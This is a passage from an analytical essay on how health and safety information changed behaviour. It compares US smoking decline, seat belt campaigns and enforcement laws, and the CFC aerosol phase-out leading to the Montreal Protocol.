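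Smoke-free laws also make smoking less convenient, since workers who have to go outside for each cigarette lose time and comfort. Warner cites research showing that employees smoke less when their workplace bans smoking. The effect of state laws is harder to measure. Several early studies found less smoking in states with stricter laws, but such laws may be easier to pass where fewer people already smoke.

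Norms and laws probably strengthened each other. By 1983, 64% of smokers told Gallup that smokers should not smoke near non-smokers. Warner argues that norms had to change somewhat before the laws could pass, and that the laws then made smoking even less acceptable. However limited the direct effect of the early years of public education, he thinks they may have prepared the country for bans that nobody would have considered in the 1960s.

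### Help with quitting

Aids to quitting explain little of the early decline. About 30 million Americans gave up smoking between 1964 and 1979, but nicotine gum was not approved until 1984. By 1970 commercial courses for smokers were earning $50 million a year, although hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. Later treatments are good value compared with most of medicine, according to Warner, but mass media campaigns are even more cost-effective.

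Anti-smoking campaigns can make only a modest contribution when many other measures are in place. *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* estimated that average consumption among English smokers fell by 10.7% between 2002 and 2009, and would have fallen by 9.5% without anti-smoking advertisements on television. The advertisements therefore account for about a ninth of the decline, which fits the small average effect of smoking campaigns reported earlier. The study found no effect from commercial advertising for nicotine replacement products.

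### How much smoking there would have been

Kenneth Warner, an economist at the University of Michigan, estimated the combined effect of the "antismoking campaign" that followed the 1964 report. He defined the campaign broadly, to include news, official warnings, private activism and the change in social norms. His statistical model used data from 1947 to 1987 to relate each year's consumption per adult to cigarette prices, measures of anti-smoking activity and the previous year's consumption.

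Because smoking is addictive, people who smoke less this year tend to smoke less next year, so the model carried the effect of each event forward into later years. Warner then removed the campaign's estimated effects from every year since 1964 to estimate how much Americans would have smoked without it.

States raised cigarette taxes repeatedly in the eight years after the 1964 report. If legislators did so because of the report, the higher taxes were part of its effect, but if they only wanted revenue, they would have raised taxes anyway. *Effects of the antismoking campaign* (Warner, 1989) therefore gives two estimates. Without the campaign, consumption in 1987 would have been 79% higher at actual prices, or 89% higher if real prices had also stayed at their 1963 level.

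The first figure, which Warner called a "pure" publicity effect, includes changed norms and any other influence on smoking, apart from price, that his measures of the campaign picked up. It is therefore much broader than an information effect as defined in the first section. Real cigarette prices fell for most of the 1970s, so by 1987 Americans had not yet faced a large, lasting increase. The small difference between the two figures therefore does not show that taxes have little effect on smoking.

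Warner and his colleague Murt separately estimated the campaign's effect from surveys of people born in different decades. Among men born between 1941 and 1950, 38% smoked in 1985, compared with the 60% the pair would have expected without the campaign. Smoking had been spreading among women as it had among men two or three decades before, and Warner and Murt argued that it would have kept spreading without the campaign. They therefore considered it a success that the share of women who smoked barely changed between 1964 and the late 1970s, though many people took this as a failure.

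Warner estimated that 56 million Americans smoked in 1985 and that 91 million would have smoked without the campaign. His two methods gave similar results, which is encouraging, but both assume that smoking would otherwise have remained popular. Nobody can check that assumption, and the estimates become less certain for later years. He had earlier estimated that consumption in 1975 would have been 20% to 30% higher without the campaign, which until then had consisted mainly of publicity and some state taxes.

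Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths*, extended this approach to deaths. They reconstructed the smoking histories of people born since 1890 and compared them with the histories they thought likely without tobacco control. They estimated that tobacco control prevented 8 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, gives a range of 7.4 to 8.3 million. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports that this was 31% of the early deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused. The share rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% between 2004 and 2012, partly because the health benefits of quitting build up over many years.

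The estimate of 8 million deaths avoided covers the combined effect of news, taxes, laws and norms, and the method cannot separate their contributions. The estimated benefit also depends on the model. Holford and colleagues credit tobacco control with about 30% of the gain in American life expectancy since 1964. *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012) used a different model and attributed at most 14% of the gain since 1960 to tobacco control.

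### Who quit first

Doctors were among the first to act on the evidence. The share of American doctors who smoked fell from about 60% in 1949 to 30% in 1964, before any warning labels, anti-smoking broadcasts or smoke-free laws. This is some of the best evidence that information about smoking could change behaviour with little help. But doctors could judge the research for themselves, and some treated patients with lung cancer, so most smokers could not be expected to respond as strongly.

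In the general population, the response depended on education. In the early 1960s, college graduates were about as likely to smoke as people who had not finished high school. By the mid-1970s, the rates differed by nearly 10 percentage points, because many graduates had quit and the rate among the least educated had hardly changed. By 2004, fewer than 10% of graduates smoked, compared with over 30% of the least educated.

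Better access to health news may explain part of the gap, but a 1956 study found that smokers with more education were more sceptical of the link between smoking and disease. Graduates may also have found it easier to quit once their friends and colleagues were quitting. In 2004 Warner noted that smoking was still normal in many blue-collar workplaces.

Tobacco taxes discourage smoking among people whom health messages do not persuade, and Warner reports that the effect is strongest among children and the poor. Taxes also take the largest share of income from poor people who keep smoking. According to Harris, the poorest fifth of American households spent 2.9% of their income on tobacco in the early 1980s, compared with 0.5% for the richest fifth.

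## Seat belts: from failed campaigns to enforced laws

Fastening a seat belt is much easier than giving up cigarettes, and federal rules had required belts in all new American cars since 1968. Yet Bigelow (1979), of the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported in *Review of Programs Designed to Encourage Use of Safety Belts* that only about 14% of people in front seats wore them. He put annual deaths on American roads at 50,000 and thought universal belt use might prevent 15,000 to 20,000 of them.

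Most drivers ignored a decade of campaigns urging them to wear seat belts, whereas most parents began laying their babies on their backs within a few years of hearing the advice. The two actions seem similar, since both are specific and free, and both protect against a terrible personal harm.

### Persuasion tested on the road

The best-designed early test used a television system with two separate cables, built for marketing studies. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, first observed drivers to find out how those who wore belts differed from those who did not. They then showed belt messages on only one cable and compared belt use among drivers from households on each cable. They found no significant difference. Poor production is unlikely to explain this result, since Bigelow describes the messages as six professionally made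 spots.

Households on both cables had the same national news and the same laws, so the comparison isolates the effect of the messages better than a before-and-after survey could. It would miss any effect that spread between the two groups through conversation, and a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect.

Other studies also found little change. In 1971 researchers gave seat belt announcements to selected American radio and television stations, which broadcast them free as a public service. *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) found that the announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes, based on 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews. Bigelow describes what appears to be the same experiment, conducted in three California towns. One town had an intensive campaign, one a moderate campaign and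 one none. Belt use did not change significantly.

Free announcements often air when few people are watching, so a group funded by industry tried paying for airtime. In 1977 it spent about $900,000 on a nine-week campaign in south-east Michigan, using advertisements it had tested on audiences beforehand. Its observers watched more than 42,000 cars at 224 junctions, and Bigelow describes the gains in belt use as very modest. Two independent surveys, with narrower samples, found no significant change.

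Two campaigns promoted seat belts in the Winchester area of England in the six months from October 1979. Cliff, in *Promoting the use of seat-belts in Wessex*, valued the airtime and newspaper space at about £50,000 and found that half of the voters surveyed had noticed the campaigns. The Wessex Positive Health Team (1980), in *Promoting the use of seat belts*, reported that front-seat belt use stayed at around 35%. It rose by up to 5% immediately after the campaigns, but the gains lasted only among women drivers.

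The British government judged its own publicity more favourably. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the transport secretary David Howell said that campaigns costing £7.8 million between 1971 and 1980 had raised average belt use from 14% to about 32%. He cited no comparison group, and newer cars or changing habits could account for part of the rise. William Rodgers, another transport secretary, acknowledged in Hansard's *Seat Belts* that belt use normally fell gradually after a campaign ended. Even if publicity caused the whole increase, about two-thirds of people in front seats still travelled without a belt after ten years of campaigns.

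### Why a well-known fact moved so few people

Ignorance explains only a little of this. Bigelow lists some false beliefs common at the time, such as the belief that a person is safer if thrown clear of a crash. But Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a study for carmakers, reported in 1985, in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives and only 41% used them.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, linked drivers' reluctance to wear seat belts to the low risk of a single trip. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On almost every trip, drivers who don't wear a belt save a little effort and come to no harm, while those who do put up with some discomfort for no apparent benefit.

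They also argued that people cannot worry about every remote danger, so they ignore those with a probability close to zero. In an earlier experiment, Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to manage an imaginary farm and offered them insurance against five hazards with the same expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss). Only 33% of players insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of a small loss.

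The risk looks very different over a lifetime. Americans made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of travel. If every trip carries the same independent risk, the lifetime chances are

death: 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

disabling injury: 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

Counting the risk over a lifetime of trips does not make wearing a belt more worthwhile, because the effort adds up too. Suppose a belt halves the chance of being killed and takes five seconds to fasten. Over 40,000 trips, wearing one would lower a driver's chance of dying in a crash by about 1 in 175 and take about 56 hours. The ratio of benefit to effort is the same for a single trip. Many people would probably find the benefit worth the effort if they considered it, but a risk of one in millions gives them no reason to consider it.

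Slovic and colleagues tried both sets of figures on 79 people, mostly students. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear belts more often, whereas only 10% of those who saw the single-trip figures expected any change in their belt use. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. Each set of figures came with a matching argument for or against belts, so the arguments may explain part of the difference. For belt use, the study recorded only what people expected to do.

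NHTSA then funded a test of actual behaviour. Waller, Li and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, used messages that Slovic's group had developed. They recruited people in North Carolina for three meetings at a community centre outside town, chosen partly because most people would have to drive there. Their analysis covers the 234 participants with usable records. At the second meeting, four groups received a message about belts and two received one about exercise and the heart. Over the next few weeks, participants telephoned up to 15 times to hear their message again. A car park attendant noted who was wearing a belt, and gave departing drivers a packet of almonds so that they would stop long enough for the attendant to check.

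Among people who had arrived at the first meeting without a belt, 29 of the 84 in the belt-message groups (35%) wore one to the third meeting, compared with 12 of the 49 in the other groups (24%). With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The true effect might be anything from a fall in belt use of about 6 percentage points to a rise of 26, so the study found no evidence that the messages worked but could not rule out a useful effect. The message about the one-in-three lifetime risk of injury was not clearly more or less effective than the others. People who received belt messages became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem, so their beliefs changed more clearly than their behaviour.

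A recent trial had a better result. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, studied 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of those who received no messages. These results are self-reported and cover a short period. By 2022, belts were also both normal and compulsory almost everywhere in the United States, so the messages encouraged young people to do what most people around them already did.

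### The car that would not start

American regulators had meanwhile tried to make belts harder to avoid. From 1972 carmakers could satisfy a federal safety rule by fitting a light and a buzzer, but drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by knotting the belt or fastening it behind the seat. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA then required every 1974 model to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts or at least pulled them out.

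At first the interlock raised belt use more than any campaign had. In a survey of 19 cities, about 67% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer and light. But many owners then disconnected the interlock. It was intrusive, and a driver could not let the engine idle without dealing with the belt. NHTSA had introduced it with hardly any trials. Congress soon prohibited the agency from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer.

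From February 1975, the rules required only a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

According to Marist Poll, NHTSA has attributed the hostility to the interlock partly to the low level of belt use at the time. The interlock enforced a habit that most buyers did not have. Later laws also required drivers to wear belts, so compulsion cannot be the whole reason the interlock failed. The early laws may have caused less anger because drivers could break them every day and rarely be stopped by police.

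### A bargain over airbags

NHTSA had always preferred equipment that protects people without effort on their part, such as airbags or belts that close automatically. It first proposed requiring such equipment in 1970, but years of delays and revisions followed. The National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007) notes that NHTSA cancelled the rule in 1981 and that the Supreme Court then ordered it to reconsider.

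In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, issued a compromise that required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, beginning with 1987 models. The government might drop the requirement if states with belt laws contained two-thirds of the population by April 1989.

The danger of driving unbelted was already well known by 1984, but manufacturers now had a strong reason to want belt laws. They set up an organisation called Traffic Safety Now and lobbied state legislatures heavily. New York's law, the first in any state, took effect in December 1984. By the time Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992, 93% of Americans lived under a belt law. The states still missed Dole's threshold, so the requirement for automatic protection also survived, and carmakers eventually met it with airbags.

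Belt use then rose quickly. Among American drivers, it rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990. National use reached 75% by about 2002 and just over 80% by 2006, and in 2025 it was 91.3% among adults in front seats. These figures come from several surveys, but differences in their methods could not account for a rise this large. Waller and colleagues noted at the time that use also jumped in Britain when belts became compulsory there, from between 30% and 40% to at least 95%.

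### A law that nobody enforces

In Puerto Rico, seat belt use seems to have depended mostly on police enforcement. Puerto Rico passed a belt law in 1973, and use was very high at first. Legislators then replaced fines with warnings for the first two offences, the police lost interest, and by late 1974 use had fallen to about 7%. A large publicity campaign in 1975, together with police warnings, raised it to about 25%. It reached 33% when fines returned and enforcement increased somewhat. Enforcement soon lapsed again, and use fell back to 7%, even though the law was still in force and further campaigns ran in 1976 and 1978.

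Most American states began with a weak law, secondary enforcement, which allows police to fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence. Primary enforcement allows police to stop a car just because the driver is unbelted. In 2002, belt use averaged 80% in places with primary enforcement and 69% in the other states. That comparison could mislead, because strict laws may have been easier to pass in states whose residents already favoured belts.

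States that switched from secondary to primary enforcement provide better evidence. Observed belt use rose by 18 percentage points in California, which switched in 1993, and by 16 in Louisiana, which switched in 1995. Georgia switched in 1996, and its initial gain was smaller but grew the next year. In all three states, most motorists understood that police could now stop them just for not wearing a seat belt.

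Winnicki (1995), in *Safety Belt Use Laws*, estimated the effects of belt laws across all the states, using records of people killed in vehicles between 1983 and 1994. These records largely avoid the problem that crash survivors may claim to have worn a belt to escape a fine. Some of his models adjusted for the victim's age and sex, the type of vehicle and the time of day. He estimated that passing a law raised belt use by at least 25% among people killed, and that primary enforcement added at least another 15%. Each extra dollar on the fine was associated with about 0.8% more belt use.

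These estimates make sense in light of Slovic's farm game. A fine is trivial next to death, but an unbelted driver who drives past a police check on the way to work is far more likely to be fined than killed. People who ignore an unlikely catastrophe will often act to avoid a small, likely loss. A British review, the Road Safety Observatory's *Seat Belts Review* (2013), likewise attributes the effect of visible policing to a greater perceived risk of a penalty.

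American police built a programme on this principle. Click It or Ticket, which followed a Canadian model, began in North Carolina in 1993 and ran as belt use there rose from 63% to 80%. The programme later spread to most other states. According to *Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes in Upstate and Long Island New York*, organisers of a national campaign first seek free news coverage, then pay for advertising, and the police follow with two weeks of highly visible enforcement. Earlier evaluations found that belt use increased in at least 43 of the 50 participating states and territories. Such evaluations measure publicity and enforcement together, and observers usually record belt use within about three weeks of the campaign, when any effect is likely to be near its strongest.

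### Did belted drivers take more risks?

Some critics argued that belt laws would save few lives because drivers who feel safer drive faster or pay less attention, an effect called risk compensation. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that the extra crashes entirely cancel the belts' protection.

Winnicki's calculations assume that a belt prevents 45% of the deaths that would otherwise occur in serious crashes. A driver who puts on a belt is therefore 0.55 times as likely to die in such a crash, and would have to drive badly enough to have about 1.8 times as many of them (1/0.55) to be no safer than before. Such a large increase in serious crashes would be hard to overlook.

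Winnicki estimated that a belt law reduces deaths by 12.6% and that primary enforcement reduces them by a further 5.9%. These figures are weak evidence against the critics because he derived them from changes in belt use, assuming that people drove as before. Injury counts are a fairer test because they include any harm from faster driving. The Transportation Research Board cites a study of Texas in which injury rates in crashes fell significantly after the state introduced fines for not wearing a belt. In North Carolina, injuries fell more when police issued citations than when they only gave warnings. Drivers could still have compensated somewhat by driving less carefully, and these results do not show what happened to pedestrians and cyclists, who would be exposed to that danger without the protection of a belt.

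Even without compensation, a law can save fewer lives than expected because the drivers who obey first tend to be the careful ones. The National Academies' review lists drinking drivers, young men and people on the road late at night among those who often remain unbelted. In 2024, according to Marist Poll, 39.7% of vehicle occupants killed in the daytime were not wearing a belt, although only about 9% of adults in front seats go without. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that an unbelted person is about seven times as likely to be killed as a belted one. Losing the belt's protection would explain a factor of less than two. Rear passengers, who wear belts less often, account for some of the rest, but unbelted people probably also have more crashes, or worse ones.

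### What the information did accomplish

Although messages persuaded few drivers, they seem to have had more influence on legislators. In Australia, newspapers, the Royal Australian College of Surgeons, the national medical association and a motoring club campaigned together for a compulsory belt law while the government was still sceptical. They needed to persuade a parliamentary majority rather than every motorist. Victoria's law took effect in December 1970, and Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* calls it the first in any jurisdiction with a large number of cars. Belt use in Australia passed 70% only after such laws were in force.

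Campaigns aimed at drivers sometimes also helped prepare for a law. In Ontario, an intensive campaign that began in 1974 raised belt use only from 15.5% to about 17.5%, but Bigelow reports a later view that it made the 1976 law much easier to accept. In France, a six-month campaign in 1973 got belt use no higher than 28%, and supporters of a compulsory law used that failure to argue for passing one later the same year. The evidence for these political effects is weaker than the evidence on belt use, because nobody can observe how Ontario would have received the law without the campaign.

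In one experiment, belt use also rose when drivers were given information about a penalty rather than about the danger of a crash. Three Florida state agencies put notices in their vehicles about an existing rule that employees must wear belts. An employee who crashed without one could lose 25% of their benefits. According to an abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club, belt use rose from about 10% in each agency to 38% in the one that used only dashboard stickers, and to 47% and 57% in the two that also asked employees to sign a sheet.

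Warnings about the danger may also work better once a law exists. Britain made wearing rear seat belts compulsory in 1991, but six years later only about half of rear passengers wore them. A £750,000 campaign then raised observed use from 48% to 59%, according to *Rear Seatbelts*, a case study from the IPA, the advertising industry's trade body. The industry has an interest in such results, and the study only compares use before and after the campaign. If the figures are right, the campaign increased rear belt use by more than the Winchester campaigns had increased front belt use before there was a law.

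## Spray cans and the ozone layer: a collective hazard with a cheap substitute

Unlike wearing a seat belt, giving up hair spray in 1975 to save the ozone layer gave an American almost no personal protection, because the damage from each can spreads over the whole planet. Yet by 1977, three years after scientists warned of the danger and before any federal ban took effect, emissions of the harmful gases from American sprays had fallen by about two-fifths.

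These gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that pushed the contents out of many spray cans. Manufacturers also used them to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean electronics. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts the amount released from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977.

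### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up, absorbs the most energetic part of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, as Rowland explained in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006). If the layer thins, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

In June 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs would destroy some of this ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and barely dissolve in rain, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

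Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to start again. One atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. In 1974, the air held about five years' worth of production. If production stayed constant, the amount in the air would grow until CFCs broke down as fast as they were released. For a gas that lasts 100 years, that happens when the air holds 100 years' worth of production, or 20 times the 1974 amount. Molina and Rowland estimated an increase to between 10 and 30 times the 1974 amount.

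They noted that the eventual supply of chlorine would be about as large as the supply of nitrogen oxide that other scientists expected from high-flying aircraft and thought would destroy 6% of the ozone layer. They did not forecast how much ozone would disappear, but they warned that because CFCs take years to rise, any loss would probably get worse for some time after people first noticed it.

Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs, so all of this was still theory. Even consumers who believed it had little selfish reason to act. In 1973 American sprays released about 2.4 pounds of CFCs per person, little more than a billionth of the world's yearly production of the two main types, so a person who gave up sprays would not have measurably changed their own risk of skin cancer.

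### The fall before the ban

Federal regulators were slow to act. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC propellants. The CPSC refused in July 1975 by three votes to two, on the recommendation of a federal task force. The same task force had called the ozone problem a subject for real concern, according to *Aerosol Sprays* (1975), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

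In September 1976 a National Academy of Sciences report confirmed that CFCs deplete ozone. CPSC then reversed its decision and began work on a ban. In May 1977 CPSC, EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a proposed timetable.

Sales of spray cans help explain the fall in emissions. Campaigners quoted by The Press said in 1975 that Americans bought about three billion cans a year, and CPSC gave a figure of 2.4 billion in 1977. If Americans also bought about three billion cans in 1973, the fall in emissions divides as follows.

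| | 1973 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs released from aerosols | 511 million lb | 300 million lb | −41% |
| Aerosol cans sold | About 3 billion | 2.4 billion | −20% |
| CFCs per can, averaged over all cans | 0.17 lb | 0.125 lb | −27% |

By these figures, roughly two-fifths of the fall in emissions came from lower can sales, and the rest came from a drop in the average amount of CFCs per can. The split is approximate because the three billion figure is a round number from a group that wanted to stress the size of the problem.

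Consumers may have bought fewer aerosol cans to protect the ozone layer, or because the United States was in recession from late 1973 to early 1975 and they were spending less on products such as hair spray. Some manufacturers also replaced aerosols with pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, which do not count as aerosol cans. CFCs per can fell partly because producers reformulated their products, changing the ingredients or design, and perhaps also because shoppers moved to brands without CFCs. To separate these causes, researchers would need monthly sales of each brand, with its price and propellant, and surveys of what buyers believed.

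Part of the change would probably have happened without the warning. Some firms had begun switching to hydrocarbon propellants such as propane and isobutane before 1974, and others had found ways to use less propellant. Without the warning, the amount of CFCs per can would therefore have declined gradually, though any growth in sales would have partly offset the effect on total use.

### Why companies switched

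Hydrocarbons were cheap, and CPSC reported that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than similar products with them. EPA expected a ban to save consumers between $58 million and $240 million a year, which is about the price difference multiplied by the 0.8 to 1.2 billion cans the ban would affect.

CFCs cost more, but they do not burn, have very low toxicity and do not decompose with age. A witness from DuPont, a large CFC producer, gave these reasons for using them at a hearing recorded in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). Propane and isobutane are flammable, so a manufacturer had to redesign the product and make the factory safer before it could use the cheaper gas. By 1977 the FDA regulated about 85% of the products that still used CFC propellants, mostly personal products such as deodorants and hair sprays.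 People spray these on or near their bodies, which may be one reason their makers were slower to change.

SC Johnson, an American maker of household products, made the best-known early switch. On 17 June 1975 its head, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFC propellants from all its production lines worldwide. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* says he acted because he thought the evidence was mounting, and that other executives in the industry called him irresponsible. The company explained the decision in full-page newspaper advertisements and put new labels on its cans saying they contained no CFCs.

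This is the company's own flattering account, but it shows how much the switch depended on substitutes. Propane and isobutane eventually saved SC Johnson millions of dollars. Where it had no alternative ready, it had to stop selling aerosols and gave up a leading position in the British antiperspirant market, which few companies would do because of an unconfirmed theory.

The new labels also addressed a problem for the whole industry. Most shoppers could not tell which sprays contained CFCs, so anyone worried about ozone had reason to avoid all of them. A company that had already stopped using CFCs could still lose sales unless it told customers. Consumers' concern could therefore have influenced manufacturers even if relatively few people stopped buying sprays, though the sales figures cannot measure that influence.

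Companies also expected regulation. The petition to CPSC was pending within months of the warning, and TIME's *Ozone Alert* said that the Academy's report set the stage for an eventual ban. A firm planning a new factory in 1976 had good reason to design it for hydrocarbons. By May 1977 firms also had a proposed timetable, so the 1977 figure does not isolate what happened without a law. Annual figures would help show how much of the fall came before the Academy's report.

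State laws probably had little direct effect. Oregon passed the first state ban in 1975, effective in 1977, but only about 1% of Americans lived there. The indirect effect may have been larger, because selling a separate formula in Oregon would have been a nuisance for a national brand, and legislators in other states, including Nevada, were holding their own hearings.

Federal warning labels came too late to explain the decline. The FDA required them only on products shipped after October 1977, and most of the decline recorded for that year must already have happened by then. The agencies hoped the labels would encourage consumers to cut back while the ban was being phased in.

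Information therefore mattered even with no law in force, and even though individuals had almost no selfish reason to act. It is unclear how much the information achieved alone, because news of the danger gave companies a reason to use a cheaper gas that many could already buy, and also made a law likely.

### The ban of 1978

The agencies issued the final rules in March 1978. From 15 October that year, companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosol products. From 15 December they could not fill cans with them, and from 15 April 1979 they could not ship such cans between states. Shops could still sell the stock they already had.

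Only five American companies made CFCs in bulk, so the first step was much easier to enforce than a rule for tens of millions of households. The EPA predicted that consumers might not notice any difference, because many manufacturers had already switched away from CFCs.

The agencies exempted products for which they considered CFCs essential, including asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insect sprays, and sprays for maintaining aircraft and cleaning electrical equipment. The rules covered CFCs only as propellants. Companies could still use them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Noise horns and plastic party streamers containing CFCs also stayed on sale until EPA banned them in 1993.

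EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting CFC use in aerosols by about 95% and eliminating nearly half of all American CFC consumption. This gives the ban too much credit if the 95% is measured from the level of the early or mid-1970s, as the second figure suggests. A 95% cut from 511 million pounds is 485 million, and 211 million of that, or 43%, had occurred by 1977. Some of this earlier fall may still be due to the ban, because companies saw it coming.

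Without the law, companies could have returned to CFCs once public attention moved on, and those whose products were hardest to reformulate might never have switched.

### Where there was no cheap substitute

Americans had largely solved the problem of spray cans, but CFC use grew quickly in refrigeration, foam and solvents, and by 1985 total use had risen back above its pre-1974 level. Because aerosols had made up more than half of American consumption in the mid-1970s, the other uses must have roughly doubled to make up for the decline in aerosols.

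The same warning applied to all these uses, since a CFC molecule from a leaking air conditioner destroys as much ozone as the same molecule from a hair spray. But consumers who could switch from a spray to a roll-on had no such easy substitute for the coolant in a refrigerator, and owners rarely knew what coolant it contained. Solvents and foam were even less visible, because manufacturers used them in factories. In 1978 EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control these uses, but it did not issue its next major limits on CFC production until 1988.

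Western European governments had the same scientific evidence, so their responses are a useful comparison. Sweden set its own aerosol ban to start in June 1979, while the Netherlands required labels on CFC sprays. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, acted later and less strictly, deciding in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols to 30% below the 1976 level by the end of 1981. It also froze production capacity, but factories were running below capacity and could still increase their output.

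Emissions from American sprays had already fallen by 41% before any federal ban. The comparison with Britain and France suggests that the science alone did not determine the response, but it does not show what made the difference. Americans bought more sprays than anyone else, and the issue got a lot of news coverage there. Britain and France had chemical companies that exported CFCs, and their governments were more sceptical of the theory.

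### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley research station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. They define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and to 73 in 1994.

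Scientists had predicted ozone loss, and the discovery showed that it was happening and was much larger than they had expected. The hole surely made governments more anxious, but scientists were still debating its cause in September 1987, when governments signed a treaty that was their first international commitment to limit CFCs. Researchers announced the most persuasive evidence, from aircraft measurements, about two weeks later.

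DuPont's position changed more slowly. Its witness at the Nevada hearing in 1975 had said that the company would voluntarily withdraw the sprays if studies showed that they harmed the ozone layer, but had not specified how much evidence would be enough. The company cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further American rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. But in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

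The timing of the 1988 announcement suggests that new evidence mattered, but it is hard to say how much, because commercial interests favoured the same decision. The substitutes for refrigeration cost more than CFCs, and customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. A company with a strong research department could expect to do well if CFCs were banned everywhere. DuPont also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone and leave foreign competitors free to sell CFCs. Both motives depended on regulation as well as on the warning.

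### The Montreal Protocol

One country could achieve little by cutting its own CFC emissions, since CFCs from everywhere mix in the atmosphere and growth abroad could cancel the reduction. In 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed a treaty in Montreal that committed them to joint limits. The parties agreed to review the evidence regularly, and they tightened the limits as it grew stronger.

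| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut to half that level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994, and end production by 1996 except for essential uses |

Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join the treaty, because those that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and the treaty extended the restrictions to exports and to some products containing CFCs. Without these restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs to everyone else.

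Poorer countries fairly objected that they had caused little of the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 its members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

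The United States also taxed the sale of CFCs from January 1990, at a rate that rose each year, which encouraged companies to recycle old CFCs and develop replacements. By January 1993 EPA reported that American production of the most damaging chemicals was more than 40% below the treaty's limits. It attributed companies' search for substitutes to the combination of the tax and the approaching deadline.

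Some of the replacements also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, an early substitute, destroy ozone too, though less of it. Hydrofluorocarbons don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members of the treaty agreed to reduce their use as well.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

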